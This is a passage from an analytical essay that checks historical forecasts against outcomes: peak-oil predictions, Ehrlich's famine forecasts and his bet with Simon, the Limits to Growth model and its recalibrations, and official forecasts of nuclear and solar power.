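| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Before 2010 | 72.9 in 2009 |
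| Deffeyes, 2005 | Late 2005 | 73.9 |
| Bakhtiari, Iranian oil planner | 2006–2007 | 73.5 and 73.2 |
| Simmons, investment banker | 2009 | 72.9 |
| Campbell, later date | 2010 | 74.7 |
| Koppelaar, Dutch oil analyst | 2012 | 76.2 |

Crude output reached 77.8 million barrels a day in 2014, above every figure in the table. Before that, the forecasters had seemed right for several years. Output was slightly lower in 2009 than in 2005, although oil had passed $100 a barrel in early 2008. Campbell (2008), in *Looking back 10 years*, wrote that events had largely confirmed the article. He added that the peak would become evident only some years after it had happened. That is true, but it also makes it hard to say when a forecast has failed.

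Of the 22 entries in the longer list, 14 give a definite year between 2005 and 2015. All 14 were wrong about total liquid fuels, because producers supplied more in 2025 than in any of those years. Laherrère's date of 2020 was also wrong, for the same reason. Six other entries give only an open-ended date, such as "2007 or later" or "2030 or later". A later peak can't contradict them, so they are more like lower limits than forecasts.

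Some forecasters kept moving their dates. Hirsch's early table gives "after 2007" for Chris Skrebowski, who edited Petroleum Review, and the longer list gives 2010. In September 2007 he told a conference to expect the peak in 2011 or 2012, according to Fabius Maximus (2008).

A graph in Gazette Nucléaire's *World oil production (EIA Monthly) and various forecasts (2001-2027)* combines 15 models. Of their predictions, 95% put the peak between 2008 and 2010, at 77.5 to 85 million barrels a day of crude and natural gas liquids (light fuels that come up with natural gas). Output on a similar definition was about 101 million in 2025. The narrow range measured how closely the models agreed, not how confident the forecast was, and the compilers had included only models that predicted a peak before 2020.

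Hirsch's own argument depended less on the date. He reasoned that preparing too early would waste a modest amount of money, while preparing too late would cause severe economic damage. Because preparation would take more than a decade, he thought governments should start at once. The National Petroleum Council's *STG Peak Oil Discussions* (2007) records three conference calls that the US energy secretary's advisers held about peak oil, two with people who expected a peak within the decade and one with people who did not.

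Hirsch's case still relied on a forecast about prices and technology. He used the Lower 48 states as a model for the world and noted that neither higher prices nor better equipment had reversed the decline in their oil production. Shale drilling reversed it a few years later. In 2010 Hirsch projected that world production would start to fall by 2015, but it did not.

### What counts as oil

Forecasters and their critics often disagreed because they counted different liquids. Conventional oil has no agreed definition. Campbell excluded very heavy oil, oil from wells in more than 500 metres of water, and oil from remote polar areas. The US Geological Survey counted all of these if the oil lay in a distinct reservoir, but left out tar sands, the extra-heavy oil of Venezuela's Orinoco belt and oil from shale. "All liquids" is the broadest measure and includes natural gas liquids and biofuels.

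Hallock, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting the limits to the availability and diversity of global conventional oil*, reconstructed production under both narrower definitions. The first two rows below show their figures, converted to barrels a day.

| Definition | 2005, million barrels a day | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, Campbell's definition | 67.0 | About 63 in 2012 |
| Conventional, Geological Survey's definition | 70.5 | About 70 in 2012 |
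| All crude | 73.9 | 77.8 in 2014 |
| All liquids | 85.1 | About 106 in 2025 |

On either definition of conventional oil, production reached its maximum in 2005, the year given in the 1995 study, which is an impressive result. But production had fallen only about 1% by 2012 on the Geological Survey's definition, and the data end there, so a later recovery can't be ruled out. In the other two rows, the forecast was wrong. Crude output in 2025 was almost certainly above its 2005 level too. In 2014 the gap between crude and all liquids was about 15 million barrels a day, and even if it had doubled by 2025, crude output would have been about 75 million barrels a day.

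The 2025 figure for all liquids comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of oil-importing countries. *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (崔, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives the agency's yearly changes, which imply 106.3 million barrels a day in 2025 and 101.5 million in 2026. The agency expects 108.1 million in 2027. The drop in 2026 is larger than any early decline that the peak forecasters described, but it happened because war between the United States, Israel and Iran cut off exports from the Gulf, not because oil in the ground was running short. By October output had recovered to 105.4 million barrels a day, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

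Laherrère conceded in 2008 that the main weakness of the Scientific American article was its restriction to conventional oil. Motorists don't care whether their fuel came from an ordinary well, so a supply forecast has to cover every liquid that can meet demand. The article's date holds up for conventional oil, as its wording specified, but its warnings about shortage and economic tension depended on the stronger claim that nothing else would fill the gap in time.

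### The check of 36 simulations

John Hallock, Charles Hall and two colleagues provide the most careful evidence for the peak forecasters. In 2004 Hallock and Hall's group had published a model of 46 countries that together produced 99% of the world's crude. Each country raised its production to meet demand until it had extracted a set share of its oil, after which output declined. The group ran the model with all 36 combinations of three totals for the world's oil (about 1.9, 2.9 and 4 trillion barrels), two rates of growth in demand, two points at which decline began (50% or 60% of the total) and three limits on how fast a country could raise its output. The resulting peaks ranged from 2004 to 2053.

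Hallock and colleagues then compared the runs with actual conventional production from 2002 to 2012. On Campbell's definition, the best run used the lowest total and was within 0.6% of actual output in 2012, while the best run with the middle total was 20% too high. The lowest total also fitted best in 30 of the 46 countries. They concluded that the low estimates of conventional oil were right and that production was unlikely to grow much again.

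Their tables don't fit that conclusion neatly. On Campbell's definition, only two of the 12 runs with the lowest total came close in 2012. The other ten were roughly 9% to 40% too high, and the worst of them was about as wrong as the worst runs with larger totals. The best limit on annual growth also changed with the definition of oil, from 5% for Campbell's to 7.5% for the Geological Survey's. With 36 runs and dates spread over half a century, one or two would probably match fairly well by chance. The team had also updated the starting figures with newer data.

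No run with a larger total came close, which is still significant. Those runs assumed that countries would produce more whenever demand rose, but conventional producers did not, even though the price more than tripled. Hallock and colleagues interpreted this as a geological limit. Recession, war and competition from unconventional oil could also have held production down, and the comparison can't separate these causes from geology. Hallock and colleagues were wrong to play down shale. They calculated that even on an optimistic estimate, the Bakken, a large American shale formation, would delay the peak by only about six months.

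### Campbell's dates for single countries

Forecasts for single countries are another test, because there are more of them. *Reflection on Colin Campbell's 1999 predictions* (smiley, 2004), by a member of an internet forum, compared Campbell's dates with production up to 2003. It covered countries that had peaked between 1996 and 2001 or that Campbell had expected to peak then.

| Result by 2003 | Countries |
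|---|---|
| Peaked roughly as forecast | Egypt, Gabon, Argentina, United Kingdom, Colombia, Norway, Oman, Congo |
| Too early to tell | Yemen, Denmark, Angola, Ecuador |
| Had not peaked | Qatar, Malaysia, China, Mexico |

Campbell had eight hits and four misses, but some of the hits were easy. He made these forecasts in 1999, when he already had data for 1998. Egypt, Gabon and Argentina had reached their highest output by then, so saying that they had peaked was as much a judgement about the past as a forecast. Congo's peak came three years before Campbell's date, outside the two-year margin that smiley thought fair. Hallock and colleagues later found that output in Colombia, Oman and, on one definition, Congo had started to rise again after 2007.

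Campbell's forecasts were most accurate for Britain and Norway. He put their peaks in 1999 and 2000, and they came in 1999 and 2001. By 2003, Britain's output was 22% below its peak. Both countries publish detailed records for their fields, and private companies there had good reasons to produce quickly, so Hubbert's method ought to work there. The forecasts for Qatar and China, where the state controls production, were among the inaccurate ones. As smiley noticed, the wrong dates tended to be too early.

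### Lynch, Deming and Bardi

Michael Lynch, an energy economist, attacked the whole approach in *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003). He mainly objected that Campbell and Laherrère, like Hubbert, treated the recoverable total as a fixed number. Their own estimates kept rising, with Campbell's going from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. By then, explorers in 30 of 57 countries had found more oil than the 1997 estimate of all the oil that would ever be recovered there.

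Lynch also disputed their reading of the evidence. Laherrère had pointed out that the first 1,920 exploratory wells in the Middle East found 723 billion barrels by 1980, while the next 1,760 found only 32 billion. He took this as a sign that the region was nearly exhausted. Lynch replied that the later wells were drilled in different places. War and sanctions had cut drilling in Iran and Iraq from about 80 rigs to 20, while companies had drilled more in Oman, Syria and Yemen, where there was less oil to find. Governments with decades of unsold oil also had no reason to look for more.

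He also tested their straight-line estimates of the size of single fields. Of 21 large British fields, only seven gave a clear result.

The evidence supports Lynch on the size of the total. Producers had extracted roughly 1,250 billion barrels of crude by the end of 2014 and output was still growing, although Campbell and Laherrère had expected it to fall after 900 billion. Lynch was less accurate about Britain. He wrote that output had dropped by less than 2% a year since 1999, but Smiley's figures give about 6%. Campbell's 1991 forecast put the start of the decline too early and its rate too high, at 10% a year, but by 2003 his view that decline would be fast was closer to the truth. Lynch's argument also gave no reason to expect conventional production to stop growing in 2005.

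David Deming, who wrote a history of peak oil theory critical of Hubbert, also considers the theory refuted. His strongest evidence is the revival of American oil production. The United States produced 21.1 million barrels a day in 2025, including natural gas liquids, after average growth of 5.1% a year since 2015, according to Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?*. That increase of about 8 million barrels a day nearly equals the entire net growth in world liquids production over the decade.

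The shale revival refutes any forecast that total oil supply would fall soon after 2005, but it does not show that conventional oil was plentiful. Without American shale oil, world output might have been roughly flat over those ten years, although OPEC could have replaced some of the missing oil.

Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence, defends the forecasters. He sits on the scientific committee of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil, which Campbell founded. In *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later*, Bardi (2018) admits that the forecasters missed the date of the world peak and misjudged unconventional oil, but he calls the theory "a valuable warning of difficulties to come". He argues that economists and officials rejected it because it conflicted with their belief in endless growth, not because the data had disproved it.

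Bardi is partly right. Conventional oil production stopped growing when Campbell and Laherrère had said it would, and the price rose from $10 to more than $100 a barrel in less than ten years. But he goes too far when he writes that historical data gave no compelling reason to dismiss the idea. By 2018, the total supply of liquid fuels had kept rising for well over a decade past the forecast date. He also saw signs in 2018 that the peak might finally be arriving, but output was higher in 2025. A warning of difficulties that gives no date can hardly fail, because oil markets always run into some.

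High prices were a major reason the forecast failed, because they made shale profitable to drill and led buyers to use less oil. The drillers were responding to the price and would have done so even if nobody had published a date for the peak. The forecast therefore did not cause its own failure, although it resembles forecasts that do.

### The outlooks that showed no peak

The official agencies did not always disagree with the geologists. In 1998 the IEA assumed a total of 2,300 billion barrels and calculated that conventional production would peak in 2014. Its 2000 outlook used a new and much larger total of 3,345 billion from the Geological Survey, and showed no peak before 2020. Boyle and Bentley suggest that staff changes or pressure from the United States and Canada might explain the reversal, but they offer no firm evidence.

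In 2001 the EIA calculated that world oil production would peak in 2016 if it then fell by 2% a year, and in 2037 if it fell by 10%. A steeper fall uses less oil after the peak, which leaves more for growth before it. The EIA explained in *The Future Is Neither as Bleak or Rosy as Some Assert* that it had taken the 10% figure from the United States, where proved reserves equalled about ten years of production. But that ratio reflects how far ahead companies prove their reserves, so it doesn't show how fast a region's production declines. In Brandt's collection of oil regions the median fall was 2.6% a year, much closer to the 2% assumption, yet world output kept rising after 2016.

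Boyle and Bentley judged the forecasts of an early peak "the most realistic" and accused the IEA of misleading the world. Bentley's own date on the longer list is 2010. The outlooks they criticised have come closer to the truth about quantities:

- A Shell scenario from 2002 had 100 million barrels a day in 2020 and 105 million in 2030. A straight line between the two gives about 103 million for 2025, some 4 million below the actual figure.
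- A European Union study from 2003 gives 111 million on the same reckoning, about 5 million too high.
- ExxonMobil's 2004 outlook gives 116 million, about 10 million too high.
- In 2008 the IEA expected 96 million barrels a day of liquid fuels in 2015. The figure for the third quarter of that year was 97.9 million.

The IEA's accurate forecast was partly luck. Fabius Maximus notes that the agency did not foresee the recession of 2008–2009 and so overestimated economic growth. These forecasters also estimated demand and assumed that producers would meet it. This method worked as long as supply could expand, but it could not predict a shortage. None of them predicted that output would drop to about 94 million barrels a day in 2020, because no study of oil could have anticipated the pandemic.

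Lynch and the IEA both foresaw enough oil, but their record on prices is much weaker. In 2003 Lynch advised oil companies to keep their debts low, choose cheap projects and prepare for the occasional price collapse. Prices rose for the next five years, so a company that took this advice would have missed much of the boom, although the collapse did come at the end of 2008. The IEA made the opposite mistake. In its 2008 outlook, it declared the era of cheap oil over and assumed an average price of $100 a barrel up to 2015, in 2007 dollars, rising to $122 by 2030. By early 2016 oil cost about $30.

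## Forecasts of famine and mineral scarcity

Forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s expected shortages of more than oil. Some thought food would run out first, and metals soon after. They argued, much as Hubbert had about oil, that nothing can keep doubling on a finite planet. That is true, but it isn't enough to predict when or why growth will stop. To get a date, each forecaster had to add assumptions about farms, families or mines.

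### What Ehrlich forecast

The most famous forecaster of famine was Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known for studying butterflies. Ehrlich (1968) wrote in *The Population Bomb* that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes governments began. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary, reprints the passage.

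In a 1971 revision, Ehrlich widened the period to "the 1970s and 1980s". He predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s, "a mere handful" compared with the numbers who would starve before the end of the century. He also wrote that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He gave no probabilities, but he called mass starvation inevitable and hedged only about its exact scale.

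Ehrlich based his forecast on two trends. The world's population was growing by 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. Food production in poor countries had kept up until about 1958 and then fallen behind, and after bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 the average person had 2% less to eat. He dismissed two developments that might prove him wrong. He thought that new varieties of wheat and rice, the so-called Green Revolution, could delay famine by "a decade or two" at the very best. He also saw "no sign" that families in poor countries were starting to have fewer children, as families in rich countries had done when those countries industrialised.

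### Famine deaths and food supply

The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) lists the famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. The table totals these deaths by decade, with those from longer famines spread evenly over their years. The food figures are three-year averages around the first year of each decade, from *Prospects for food and nutrition*, a report by the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

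| Decade | Famine deaths, millions | World food supply at the start of the decade, kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 4.2 | 2,411 |
| 1980s | 1.6 | 2,549 |
| 1990s | 1.0 | 2,704 |
| 2000s | 0.5 | 2,789 |

Ehrlich forecast at least 100 million deaths in the 1970s, about 24 times the number in the table. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, about 130 million people died in famines between 1870 and 1970, or 13 million in an average decade. Forecasting that average for the 1970s would have been only about three times too high.

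This comparison is a little unfair to Ehrlich, because the list leaves out people who die of ordinary, chronic hunger. He counted them, and he pointed out that disease usually kills starving people before starvation does. But his forecast about the death rate, which doesn't depend on deciding who starved, failed too. The rate fell from 13 deaths per 1,000 people a year in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, according to Wikipedia's article *The Population Bomb*.

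Ehrlich was closer to the truth about some regions than about the world as a whole. In an earlier set of FAO figures, food supply in South Asia fell from 2,017 kilocalories in the mid-1960s to 1,986 in the mid-1970s. In sub-Saharan Africa it was no higher in 1980 than in 1970. Around 1970, some 960 million people in developing countries, 37% of the population, were undernourished. The emergency he described was real, and a run of bad harvests in India could have made the 1970s much worse.

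The famines that did happen mostly had other causes. More than half of famine deaths in the 1970s came from the Khmer Rouge's rule in Cambodia, the blockade of Biafra in Nigeria and Indonesia's war in East Timor. The deadliest famine was in Bangladesh in 1974, where about 1.5 million people died. Floods had made people expect a shortage, and food prices soared. But the amount of food per person had not fallen, according to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013). Many people starved because they could not afford the food.

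### Higher yields and smaller families

Farmers fed the larger population mainly by growing more on each hectare, as Our World in Data's *Does population growth lead to hunger and famine?* (2018) explains. Cereal yields rose from about 1.8 tonnes per hectare in 1970 to a little over four by the early 2020s, while the area harvested grew by only about a tenth.

The Green Revolution accounts for much of the early gain. Traditional wheat grows tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its heads get so heavy that the stalks fall over. In Mexico the plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed short varieties that stay upright and put more of their growth into grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, so the change was under way before Ehrlich's book came out. Borlaug was cautious, saying in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the new methods could feed the world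 for three decades if governments used them fully.

Falling birth rates can't explain why the famines forecast for the 1970s didn't happen. If the world's population had kept growing by 2% a year from 3.7 billion in 1970, it would have reached 4.5 billion in 1980, only slightly more than the actual figure of about 4.4 billion. Falling birth rates had a much larger effect over half a century. Women had about five children each in the late 1960s and have just over two today. If growth had stayed at 2% a year, there would have been about 10.6 billion people in 2023 instead of 8.1 billion.

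FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023* puts the food supply in 2023 at 3,016 kilocalories per person. The same food would have provided about 2,300 each for 10.6 billion people, slightly less than in 1970. Farmers would probably have grown more for a larger population, so this overstates the effect. Still, it suggests that Ehrlich was right that better seeds alone could not keep raising food per person forever while the population grew that fast, but badly wrong about whether that growth would last.

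Other forecasters extended the trend even further than he did. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted past population figures to a curve whose growth rate rises with the population. Such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which for theirs was Friday 13 November 2026. The choice of day was partly a joke (DeGeurin 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The curve still fitted fairly well in 1990, when the real population was slightly ahead of it. Then growth slowed, and when the date came there were about 8.3 billion people.

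### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich, who died in March 2026 at 93, never accepted that he had been fundamentally wrong. In a 2009 article, he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, wrote that perhaps its most serious flaw was that it was "much too optimistic about the future".

One defense of *The Population Bomb* was that critics had mistaken scenarios for forecasts. The book does contain several invented stories of disaster, and Ehrlich told readers that none of them would come true as written. But he predicted hundreds of millions of deaths in the prologue, in his own voice and with dates.

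The other defence was that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger or related diseases since 1968. If that is right, it comes to between five and seven million deaths a year over 41 years. Ehrlich had forecast at least ten million a year for the 1970s and far more after that, and his book quoted an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving each year. By his own numbers, deaths from hunger fell while the population nearly doubled. The defence shows only that hunger continued, which nobody had denied, whereas Ehrlich had forecast that things would get much worse.

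He could not claim that his warning had prevented the famines, because he had predicted they would happen despite any crash programme.

Ehrlich's certainty also affected what he was willing to recommend. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objects to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called him a visionary. She points out that he wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men with several children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help. Her title overstates the case, since he was right about hunger in his own day. But the sterilisation proposal depended on famine being certain, and it would have looked far harder to defend if he had attached a probability to his forecast.

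### The bet with Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich had the effect of scarcity backwards. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and the high price leads people to look for more of it, use less of it or find a substitute. Simon expected these responses to more than make up for the shortage, so raw materials would become cheaper in the long run. He offered to bet on it, and let his opponents choose any raw material and any date more than a year away.

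Ehrlich and two physicists, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted Simon's bet in 1980. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of 29 September. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference; if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would.

Over the next ten years the world's population grew by more than 800 million, but Ehrlich's group lost. The sum works out roughly like this:

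- US consumer prices rose by about 58%, so the metals had to be worth about $1,580 in 1990 to have kept their value.
- They were worth about $1,000, or much the same in cash as in 1980.
- The gap was about $580. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Tin accounted for the largest part of the loss to Ehrlich's group, about $227. It cost $8.72 a pound in 1980, so $200 bought 22.9 pounds. In 1990 the price was $3.88, which made the tin worth $89, when it needed to be worth $316 to keep up with inflation. The price of chromium fell only from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound, but that still cost the group about $126 because prices in general had risen so much.

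The real price of the metals fell by about 36%. Some accounts report a fall of 57.6% because they compare the cheque with the original $1,000, but the cheque was in 1990 dollars, so the right comparison is with $1,580.

### Running the bet again

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, followed the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 to see who would have won if the two sides had bet in other years. Ehrlich would have won more than half of the ten-year bets, and by a wide margin. In a similar exercise in 2010, the investor Paul Kedrosky found that Simon would have won eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s but only four of the ten starting in the 1990s.

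These reruns are weaker evidence than they seem. Starting a new ten-year period every year gives 98 periods between 1900 and 2007, but only ten of them don't overlap, and a single commodity boom can decide the result in many of the 98. The actual bet began near the end of one such boom. A deep recession followed, and in 1985 the international cartel that had been propping up the tin price collapsed. Simon's mechanism may well have contributed to the outcome too, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether it did.

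The result of a single bet is weak evidence for either theory. Suppose the basket gets cheaper in 60% of ten-year periods if Simon's theory is right, and in 40% if Ehrlich's is. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should, after seeing Simon win, put the chance that he is right at only 60%. Simon would probably have lost if he had bet twenty years later, and that result would have been equally weak evidence for Ehrlich.

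Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as an investor would. Simon was in effect selling the metals short, which means promising to supply them later, hoping they will be cheaper by then. Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. Simon thought that raw materials in general would get cheaper, so he should have insisted on a basket with as many of them as possible, because any five metals might go up by bad luck.

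Metal prices were also a poor test of what the two men disagreed about, because Ehrlich had forecast famine, which has little to do with the price of tungsten. In 1995 he and Stephen Schneider, the climatologist from the cooling debate, offered Simon a new list of bets. One was that the years 2002 to 2004 would be warmer on average than 1992 to 1994, which they would have won. Simon refused them all. According to *Truth Serum*, a post about the offer, he replied that the new bets were not really about human well-being. He compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics, and said his opponents wanted to bet on things like the condition of the track. His objection was reasonable, but it also applies to the bet he won on metal prices.

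### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Dennis Meadows, published *The Limits to Growth*. The team's computer model, World3, links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, so that each affects the others. The "standard run" assumes that people go on behaving as they had before 1970. In this run, industry grows until the easily mined resources run low, and extracting the rest takes more and more machinery. Eventually there is too little investment to replace worn-out factories, so industrial output falls, and food and population follow.

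The team ran the model many times with different assumptions, including twice the resources, better technology and smaller families. Some runs ended in collapse and others in a stable world. The team had good reason to present these as scenarios, because nobody knew how large the resources were or how much pollution the Earth could absorb, and they wanted to show how a growing system tends to behave when it meets a limit. They warned that the graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year. They did make one conditional forecast, that if trends continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits "within the next one hundred years".

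Readers found dates anyway, some of them in a table of minerals. The team gave the number of years that known reserves would last at current use, and then the shorter time they would last if use kept growing. If *s* is the first number and *r* the growth rate, the second is:

years left = ln(1 + *r* × *s*) ÷ *r*

Known copper reserves would have lasted 36 years at a constant rate of use, but only about 21 years if use grew by 4.6% a year. With five times the reserves, the same growth gives 48 years. Critics later quoted the 21-year figure as a failed forecast that copper would run out in the early 1990s. It was a projection, and *The Limits to Growth* gave the larger figure beside it to allow for new discoveries. But the calculation was easy to misread, because copper reserves, like oil reserves, grow as companies find more. They were about 308 million tonnes then, and in 2025 the US Geological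 Survey put them at about 980 million, or roughly 43 years of current mining, despite heavy use in between.

The standard run was the other source of dates, since its graph runs from 1900 to 2100 and readers can measure when the peaks occur. *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* dates the start of industrial decline in that run to the mid-2020s and the start of population decline to the mid-2030s. In the blog post *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, the writer, who always says that models are not predictions, now thinks we are close to being able to forecast a collapse the way we forecast a storm's path. Jørgen Randers, a member of the original team, gave his 2012 book *2052* the subtitle "A Global Forecast for the Next Forty Years".

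### Comparing World3 with the data

Graham Turner made the first detailed comparisons of the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* with real data, and found that the data best matched a run that ended in collapse. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four scenarios. In the two that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade, but only one of them ends in collapse, which is caused by pollution. The scenario with the mildest declines fitted worst, but the differences in fit were rarely large and sometimes insignificant.

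That last finding matters most because all of the scenarios have the world growing for decades before they diverge, so we can't learn much from data from those years about which one we are in. Hubbert's logistic curve had the same weakness. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) add that researchers can't easily use available data to check the two parts of the model that determine how growth ends, which are the remaining resources and the long-lasting pollution.

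Nebel, Kling and colleagues published the most recent recalibration, *Recalibration of limits to growth*, in 2024. They used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's settings until its output came as close as possible to eight series of real data, rather than choosing among the old scenarios. The improved model still shows overshoot and collapse in the coming decade. The recalibration mainly raised most of the peaks and moved them a few years later. The settings that changed most included how long industrial equipment lasts and how long pollution takes to do harm.

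Supporters take this as confirmation, and it shows that the collapse in the standard run wasn't an accident of the settings chosen in 1972. It is much weaker evidence about the real world. Nebel's team changed the settings but kept the structure, in which a fixed stock of resources gets harder to extract and extraction takes up more of industry's capital. Such a model will tend to produce a peak followed by a fall whatever growth data it is fitted to, and the data can only shift the date. Peak-oil forecasters moved their dates in much the same way. World industrial output was still growing in 2025, so if *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* reads the standard run correctly, the decline should show up in the statistics within the next few years.

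## Official forecasts of nuclear power, solar power and oil demand

The forecasters of famine and scarcity were mostly academics working in small groups. Government agencies have larger staffs and better data, but their energy forecasts have also been badly wrong, some too high and others too low. In the 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast at least eight times as much American nuclear power for 2000 as the country had that year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) then spent about two decades publishing solar power forecasts that were far too low. Its most contested projection today is that world oil demand will stop growing around 2030.

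### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the most famous promise about nuclear power. He told a meeting of science writers that the next generation could reasonably hope to have electricity at home that was "too cheap to meter". In the same speech he expected famine to end and people to live far longer. None of this was an official forecast. Strauss had told the audience that a serious government body should not make predictions and that he was speaking only for himself.

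Strauss did not name the source of this power, and people have argued about it ever since. Commercial reactors run on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, but the AEC also had a secret programme on fusion, the joining of light ones. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued that Strauss had probably meant fusion and could not say so.

In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), makes a strong case that Strauss meant fission. He found no evidence in Strauss's papers that the phrase referred to fusion, and the staff's suggestions for the speech were about the civilian reactor programme. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about the phrase and about power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He replied that the day might be "close at hand". When he disclosed the fusion programme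 in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

Electricity companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994) puts construction at 60–70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so most of the cost would remain even if fuel were free.

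### Reactors for 1980 and 2000

The AEC and its counterparts abroad did publish forecasts with numbers and dates. They forecast capacity, the most power that plants can produce at one time. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the output of one large reactor. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm, 1975), an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), listed earlier forecasts of US capacity in 1980.

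| Year of forecast | US nuclear capacity forecast for 1980, GW |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 |
| 1964 | 75 |
| 1967 | 145 |
| 1970 | 150 |
| 1972 | 132 |
| 1974 | 102 |
| Actual capacity in 1980 | 52 |

The oldest forecast was the most accurate. Forecasters had reason to raise their figures because utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. But utilities later cancelled many of those orders.

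The forecasts for 2000 were much further off.

| Forecast | Area | Capacity forecast for 2000, GW | Actual capacity in 2000, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | United States | 825–1,500 | 98 |
| AEC, 1974 | United States | 850–1,400 | 98 |
| IAEA, 1975 | World | 3,600 | 350 |
| European forecast, 1967 | Six countries | 370 | 90 |
| French planners, late 1970s | France | 158 | 63 |

The outcome was less than an eighth of the AEC's minimum forecast, even though the agency had given a range that appeared to allow for uncertainty. In 1975 the agency that had taken over the forecasts lowered the minimum to 625 GW, according to ORNL, the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. That was still more than six times the outcome.

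The European forecast, one of the precisely worded examples in Open Philanthropy's review, put the installed power of the European Economic Community at 3,700 megawatts in 1970 and 370,000 in 2000. The quoted sentence does not include the word "nuclear", but it must mean nuclear power, because the six member countries already had far more than 3,700 megawatts of coal and hydroelectric plants. In 2000 those six had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear power, most of it in France, so capacity had grown about 24-fold in 30 years instead of the hundredfold forecast. Even the much larger European Union of 2015 had only about 122,000 megawatts, judging by figures in World Nuclear News' *EU nuclear trade body calls for 100 new reactors by 2050*.

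### What held nuclear power back

Most forecasters expected electricity use to keep growing as it had since the war. Goodman and Krymm describe a "firm belief" that it would rise by 7–8% a year in industrial countries for the rest of the century. At that rate, US demand would have multiplied six to eight times between 1973 and 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett found that it grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 but by only 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993, a rate that would have doubled it by 2000. Forecasters had therefore planned for roughly three to four times as much electricity as Americans went on to use. In proportional terms, this accounts for about half of the AEC's error.

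The French government kept building reactors after American utilities had stopped ordering them, but its planners also overestimated electricity demand. They used the rule that demand doubles every ten years. In 1973 they forecast 750 terawatt-hours of demand in 2000, about 75% more than the French actually used, according to Global Chance, a French association. France therefore ended up with much less nuclear capacity than its planners had projected, despite its huge building programme.

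Costs also rose far beyond the estimates. Gielecki and Hewlett report a study of 75 American plants that compared the estimated cost at the start of construction with the final cost, both in 1982 dollars and excluding interest.

| Construction began | Estimate at the start, dollars per kilowatt | Final cost, dollars per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1967 | 298 | 623 |
| 1970–1971 | 404 | 1,407 |
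| 1974–1975 | 615 | 2,346 |
| 1976–1977 | 794 | 2,132 |

Utilities learned to raise their first estimates, but plants still cost two to four times the estimates. Even when the plants were 90% complete, the estimates were about 14% too low. Companies had moved to very large plants before they had much experience with smaller ones. The larger plants took so long to build that the delays cost more than the extra size saved.

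Regulation added to the costs. After accidents at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC required new equipment, inspections and procedures. The average plant's staff grew from 150 in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990. But Three Mile Island can't have caused the slump in orders, because utilities placed their last order of that era in 1978, a year before the accident. They finished none of the reactors they had ordered after 1973.

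Goodman and Krymm knew about most of these risks. They mentioned financing, licensing and public acceptance, and noted that nobody could yet quantify several of them. They also admitted that estimates of demand elasticity (how much the quantity people buy changes with price) came only from small price changes and offered little guidance after the price of oil had quadrupled. Expensive oil made nuclear fuel look cheap, but it also encouraged people to use less energy of every kind. They still published a reference figure of 3,600 GW, and added that it would hardly change if fossil fuel prices fell by a third.

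### Solar power in the *World Energy Outlook*

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* sets out several scenarios for the world's energy. In 2000 the agency expected the world to have 18 GW of solar panels by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The actual figure was more than 700 GW.

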